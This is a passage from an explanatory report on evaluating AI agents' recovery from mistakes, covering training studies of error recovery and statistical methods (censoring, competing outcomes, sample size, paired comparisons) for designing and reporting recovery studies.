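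Li and Cai used ReflectPO to train Qwen3-8B on a separate collection of tasks, then tested it on BFCL-v3 and τ²-Bench. Its overall score rose from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 after training with Reinforce++, a standard reinforcement learning method. But its recovery rate per wrong step was only 2.49 percentage points higher than with Reinforce++, which left the original rate of about 19% largely unchanged. Nearly half of ReflectPO's advantage in overall score came from crediting actions more finely in ordinary runs, without any recovery examples. ReflectPO also reduced the number of errors, which probably explains much of the rest.

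In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to deal with failing tools. Their software made tools time out, reject requests or return wrong data. In some training tasks a retry could work, in others the agent had to switch to another tool, and in the rest no solution remained. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B succeeded on 402 new customer service tasks in the same retail setting. The "recovery notes" list substitute tools, rules for retrying, and past recovery rates for each kind of error.

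| | Tools working | Tools failing |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Original model with recovery notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, with recovery notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Training that included practice with faults raised success with failing tools by 6.3 points but barely changed success with working ones, whereas better general competence should have raised both. In tests on a larger set that included training tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation didn't help with failing tools, so the practice with faults was probably important.

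The recovery notes helped more than the training did, at least when a tool reported its own failure. When a tool returned false information, the notes lowered success slightly, from 33.8% to 29.2%, but the trained model with the same notes reached 39.8%. These cases more closely resemble an agent having false beliefs of its own.

Little of the gain carried over to unfamiliar settings. Without notes written for the new setting, training raised success by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points (three tasks out of 200) on BFCL. On telecom tasks, any change was too small to distinguish from noise. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained each model only once, so a repeat could easily give different figures. They also gave no reward for stopping when a task had become impossible, so their results don't show that the agent learned when to give up.

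### Lessons that fix only one task

Agents can also learn by writing lessons for later tasks, without any change to the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested three such systems. They gave each model tasks it had already failed three times. The agents could draw lessons only from failed runs, and nobody told them which requirement they had missed.

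The lessons helped agents complete some of the tasks they came from, but rarely improved results on new tasks and sometimes made them worse. Continuing for 800 tasks didn't change this. Many lessons were wrong. In one case, a note to go back before starting a new search became a rule to always go back from a results page. On household tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misidentified the cause of the failure in 31.0% of its updates.

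Wrong lessons were only part of the problem. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct, the agents repaired slightly more of the original tasks in all five combinations of model, system and benchmark. But in four of the five, they did no better on new tasks than agents without any lessons. The correct lessons were often too closely tied to the details of one task.

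Learning from successful runs improved results on new tasks more than learning from failures did, even when agents received official feedback on those failures. In CUA-Recovery, recovery examples worked better than successful runs, but each of those examples ends with a repair that worked, whereas a failed run shows only what didn't work. The studies also differ in that only Hu and colleagues retrained the model itself. Together, they suggest that agents benefit from seeing a mistake along with a successful repair.

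### Recovery, competence or a habit?

The gains in CUA-Recovery have at least three possible explanations. The model may have become better at recovering, better at using computers in general, or more inclined to report errors whether or not there are any.

General competence could explain nearly all of the gain in completed takeovers. The takeover tasks typically chain three shorter tasks. If the model completed each one as often as it does from a clean start, and the outcomes were independent, it would complete all three 0.08% of the time without training, 0.3% after training on successful runs and 1.5% after training on recoveries. The observed rates were 0.2%, 0.3% and 1.9%. The calculation is crude, because the takeovers begin partway through a task and both measures allow three tries, but it fits the results without assuming that recovery improved.

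The improvement from a clean start is also ambiguous, because agents make new mistakes in those runs and may have become better at fixing them. Counting errors and recoveries separately would help, but the recovery rate would still depend on which errors each model still made. It would be fairer to give both models the same bad states and check whether they repair the specific error, and to measure general competence in a separate test without errors or faults. Bench2Robust comes closest to this, but only for simulated tool faults.

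The higher rate of noticing errors needs a different check, which is how often the model suspects errors in histories that have none. Every history in the recovery training set contained an error, so the model could have learned that something is usually wrong. Hu and colleagues' judge credited an agent for suspecting a problem in the earlier work, even if it didn't identify the actual mistake. As with single answers, a high rate of noticing errors means little without the false alarm rate.

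A habit of reporting errors can't be the whole explanation, since the trained model also met more requirements and completed more tasks from a clean start. Researchers could tell both models that the history contains an error, to test whether the trained model had become better at repairing errors as well as noticing them. If its advantage disappeared, it had mainly learned to look for problems; otherwise, it had also become better at fixing them or at finishing the task.

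## How should a recovery study be designed?

A developer who retrains an agent to recover, or an operator choosing between two agents, needs a study that measures recovery directly. Most of the study's design decisions have to be made before the first run, because they can't be resolved from the logs afterward.

### Choosing the quantity and the definitions

A recovery study should name its main measure in advance, because two agents can rank differently on different measures. The right measure depends on what the study is for. An operator deciding how long to leave a derailed agent alone needs the probability that it recovers within a given number of steps, such as 20. A developer comparing two models needs to know how well each recovers from the same derailed state. A company estimating its losses needs the number of unrecovered derailments per run, which also depends on how often the agent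 derails.

The study should also say whether its result is meant to cover only the tasks tested or similar tasks too. In its *New Report* on AI evaluation (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population has a larger margin of error, and some pairs of models differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. A claim about recovery in office work generally needs the larger margin.

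The next step is to define what starts a derailment, what ends it, how long a recovery must last, and whether leftover damage disqualifies it. Fixing these definitions before anyone sees the results prevents researchers from choosing the ones that make their agent look best. Trying the scoring on a few invented logs can also reveal mistakes. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures how consistently agents succeed or fail when they repeat a task. In the first version, a slight overestimate of the spread in outcomes pushed the score below zero for any task with mixed results, and the software rounded it up to zero. As a result, an agent that succeeded nine times in ten scored the same as one that succeeded five times in ten. Readers noticed the problem after release. The corrected formula, (2*p* − 1)² for a success rate *p*, gives these agents 0.64 and 0, respectively.

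### Collecting and labelling the runs

Researchers should sample whole runs without regard to how they ended, because failed runs alone would underrepresent recoveries. If labelling is expensive, they can label every failed run and a random quarter of the successful ones, then count each derailment from the successful runs four times.

A step limit can end a run before the agent has had time to recover. A derailment that begins at step 190 of a 200-step run has only ten steps to resolve, and the slowest recovery that Duan and colleagues recorded took 78. One solution is to measure recovery within a fixed window, such as 50 steps, and count only derailments that begin at least that many steps before the limit, so each has the full window to resolve.

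Annotators can then mark onset, recognition and recovery, preferably without knowing which agent produced the run. The log should also record why each run stopped, because the analysis treats finishing, crashing and hitting the limit differently.

### One hundred derailments

Suppose the runs contain 100 derailments. The agent recovers from 40, fails irreversibly in 25, and is still derailed in 35 when the run hits its limit. Altogether it spends 800 steps derailed.

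The 35 are censored, while irreversible failure is a *competing outcome*. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains that in medical studies, the event of interest may still happen after censoring but can never happen after a competing outcome.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies the same distinction to maths answers. One model made three attempts to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. It gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one attempt, gave a wrong answer after 3,032 in another, and was still calculating in the third when it reached the limit of 4,096. Its accuracy among finished answers is 50%, but would have been 100% with a limit of 2,000 tokens.

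Without further assumptions, we can say only that the eventual recovery share for the 100 derailments lies between 40%, if none of the 35 would have recovered, and 75%, if all of them would have.

Assuming constant per-step probabilities, as in the three-state model, gives a single figure:

*r* = 40/800 = 0.05

*b* = 25/800 ≈ 0.031

eventual recovery share = *r*/(*r* + *b*) ≈ 62%

The 62% is 40 out of the 65 derailments that ended. Applying it to all 100 derailments means assuming that the other 35 would have ended in the same proportions.

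The share that recovers within *d* steps is

[*r*/(*r* + *b*)] × [1 − (1 − *r* − *b*)ᵈ]

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives a general rule for how many steps a fitted chain needs to come close to its eventual success rate, which can help set the limit for the next study. In this example, the recovery share comes within one percentage point of 62% after 49 derailed steps.

Loops violate the assumption. Suppose the 65 derailments that ended averaged three steps each (195 in total), and the other 35 were loops that ran for about 17 steps each until the limit. The total is still 800 steps and the formula still gives 62%, but if the loops would never have ended, the true share is 40%. Derailments reach the limit because they are hard to escape, so their outcomes especially should not be estimated from those of the other derailments.

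### Drawing the recovery curve

This problem is visible in the timing but not in the totals. The table shows another invented set of timings with the same totals. The 15 derailments that were cut off after five steps had begun near the end of their runs.

| Steps since onset | Still derailed and observed | Recover | Fail for good | Hit the limit | Estimated share recovered so far | Estimated share still derailed |
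|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20% | 75% |
| 7 | 60 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 38.75% | 43.75% |
| 12 | 35 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 45% | 25% |
| 16 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 45% | 25% |

At step 7, the agent recovers from 15 of the 60 derailments still under observation, or a quarter. An estimated 75% of all derailments last that long, so step 7 adds a quarter of 75%, or 18.75 percentage points, to the recovery share. This method is called the *Aalen–Johansen estimator*. By step 16, an estimated 45% have recovered, 30% have failed for good and 25% are still derailed, so an estimated 45% to 70% will eventually recover.

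The constant-probability formula gives 46% at step 16, so it describes the observed period well. Its extrapolation to 62% is questionable because no agent recovered after step 12.

A common mistake is to use the better-known Kaplan–Meier method and treat irreversible failures as censored. This would give 49% at step 16, because it assumes that an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file could still recover. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues, 2021) measured such errors for 186 types of side effect in 17 drug trials. On average, the Kaplan–Meier estimates were about 1.2 times the Aalen–Johansen ones. A constant-rate formula that ignored competing outcomes gave estimates twice as large, but a version that included them did well. The simple share was off by less than 5% on average, but its errors depended on the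 amount of censoring. In the table, where over a third of derailments are censored, the simple share is 40% instead of 45%.

All of these methods assume that censored derailments were as likely to recover as those that continued. This assumption fails when a harness stops a run because it detected a loop. Stegherr and colleagues faced a similar problem with patients who left a trial because of their illness, and counted leaving as a competing outcome. A recovery study can count "stopped for looping" as a competing outcome too.

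Researchers can test whether recovery gets less likely over time by fitting a regression that treats each derailed step as a separate observation. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used this kind of regression on 84,540 runs in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Their model gives each step its own baseline risk, so it doesn't assume the risk is constant. For derailments, the regression would need three possible outcomes at each step: recovery, irreversible failure, or neither.

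If the curve flattens well before the limit, a *mixture cure model* can estimate how many derailments would never end in recovery. López-Cheda, Jácome and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating lengths-of-stay of hospitalised COVID-19 patients using a non-parametric model*, write the share still waiting for an event at time *t* as

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* *S*₀(*t*)

Here *p* is the share who will ever have the event, and *S*₀ is the curve for those people alone. The "cured" are those who never have the event, so in a recovery study they would, confusingly, be the agents that stay stuck. If the recovery curve is still rising at the limit, we can't use the model to tell a slow recovery from an endless loop.

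### Recovery times and relapses

The median recovery in the table took 4.5 steps, but like the ReInBench medians, this figure excludes derailments without a recovery. If every run had stopped after six steps, the median would have been two, because the slower recoveries would not have been counted. López-Cheda and colleagues describe the same bias in hospital stays. Of 2,453 patients, 311 were still in hospital when the data ended, and leaving them out made stays look too short.

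The median recovery time among recovered cases can get worse when an agent improves. If an agent learns to escape from difficult loops after 30 steps, those new recoveries can raise its median. Reporting the share of all cases recovered within 5, 20 and 50 steps avoids this, because a new recovery never lowers any of these shares.

A study should estimate a separate curve for relapses, measured from each recovery to the return of the same error. A run that hits the step limit before relapsing is censored, while finishing the task is a competing outcome because an agent that has finished can't relapse.

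Leaving relapses out can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent recovers from 80% of derailments but relapses after half of its recoveries, with the same chances each time. If *x* is its chance of eventually making a lasting recovery, then

*x* = 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5*x*)

which gives *x* = 67%. An agent that recovers 70% of the time and never relapses does better, yet a study that counts each relapse as a new event would report 80% for the first agent and 70% for the second.

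### How many derailments are enough?

To tell recovery shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent derailments. For 50% and 60%, this is 385, and a slightly more exact version gives 388. The number of runs may be larger. Kimi K2.5 made 271 errors in 343 desktop runs in ReInBench, so collecting 390 would have taken about 490 runs.

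Derailments in the same task are rarely independent. The *intraclass correlation*, *ρ*, is the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. With *m* derailments per task, the required number of derailments grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, called the *design effect*. With four derailments per task and *ρ* = 0.2, the factor is 1.6, and each group needs about 620 derailments from 155 tasks.

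Adding derailments from the same tasks soon stops helping. At *ρ* = 0.2, even an unlimited number from one task would provide only as much information as five independent ones, so no study with fewer than 78 tasks per group could reach the target. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend using more tasks rather than running each task more times. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

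A correlation of 0.2 may be optimistic. Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 for task success on GAIA, depending on the model and task difficulty. If recovery behaves similarly, a study with four derailments per task would need between 740 and 1,290 derailments per group. Even a small correlation matters when each cluster contains many runs. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, an agent study from 2026, a correlation of 0.077 raised the required sample from 97 to 164 runs per group.

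A pilot study can give a rough value for *ρ*, but planning for a range of values is safer. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations from medical research in which pilots were usually too small to estimate *ρ* well.

If the final sample is small, the report should give the smallest difference the study could have reliably detected. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does this for coding models. For one model, that difference was 34.9 points, so a null result would not have ruled out an effect of 27.6 points, the size of another effect in the same study.

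### Comparing two agents

Two agents' own derailments can differ in difficulty, even in a large sample. If a new agent avoids most easy errors and is also better at recovering from every kind, its overall recovery rate can still be lower than the old agent's, because more of its remaining errors are hard ones.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy derailments, recovered | 80 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
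| Hard derailments, recovered | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Overall recovery share | 60% | 40% |
| Derailments without recovery | 60 | 36 |

The new agent's recovery share is 20 points lower because most of its remaining derailments are hard. Comparing only shared tasks, as Duan and colleagues did, removes part of this difference.

Starting both agents from the same bad states removes the remaining differences in what they have to recover from. Letta did this, and so did Hu and colleagues when they compared a model before and after training. Their main results, however, come from each agent's own failures, so they can't show whether GPT 5.5 recovers better than Claude Opus 4.8.

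Sharing states between agents takes some engineering. Hu and colleagues converted every agent's actions into a common format so that one agent could continue from another's history, and they turned off automatic updates and notifications so that replays would reproduce the same state.

Starting both agents from the same derailed states can also reduce the sample needed. Suppose that only the new agent recovers in 20% of states, only the old one recovers in 10%, and both have the same result in the rest. About 230 states from different tasks would then be enough to detect the ten-point difference, compared with nearly 390 separate derailments for each agent. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of how models name people, correlation within prompts reduced the 2,400 answers to an effective sample of 407 for comparing prompts. The same correlation made comparisons between models more precise,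 because every model had answered the same prompts.

*VRL-Bench* (2026) compares ways of retrying a whole task, testing each on the same set of initial failures. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the MiniWoB web tasks, plain retries solved 76 of the 157 tasks that had failed at first, the Reflexion method solved 86, and the VEX² method solved 118. Without the plain retries, a reader might have credited VEX² with all 118. The benchmark also compares speed only on tasks that both methods solved, so that solving harder tasks doesn't make a method look slow.

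Shared states taken only from one agent's failures would include errors that agent couldn't fix but leave out those only the other agent couldn't fix. It would be fairer to take states from the onset of derailments in both agents' whole runs and report the results by which agent produced the state. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader starting point, with 1,216 test cases modelled on the errors of 12 agents and an adjustable delay between the error and the takeover.

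Scores on shared states don't measure how often an agent will get into such states, which an operator also needs to know. The study therefore also has to include each agent's own runs and report the number of derailments per run and the number left unrecovered.

### What to report

- The main quantity, the definitions of derailment and recovery, and whether the researchers fixed them before seeing outcomes.
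- How the researchers chose the runs, who labelled them, and how often the labellers agreed before discussion.
- The numbers of tasks, runs and derailments, with separate counts for recovery, irreversible failure and censoring.
- The step limit, any rule that stops runs early, and any outside help the agent received.
- The share recovered within several fixed numbers of steps, with margins of error that allow for correlation within tasks.
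- How long a recovery had to last, and how many recoveries ended in relapse.
- The steps, tokens and money spent while derailed, including in runs that never recovered. Averages need a measure of spread, because Princeton's tracker finds that agents' use of resources varies widely between runs of the same task.
- The side effects left after recovery, such as wrong files, stray messages and duplicate payments, and how the researchers looked for them. The replay test in *Lost in Recovery* can find some that a screenshot would miss.
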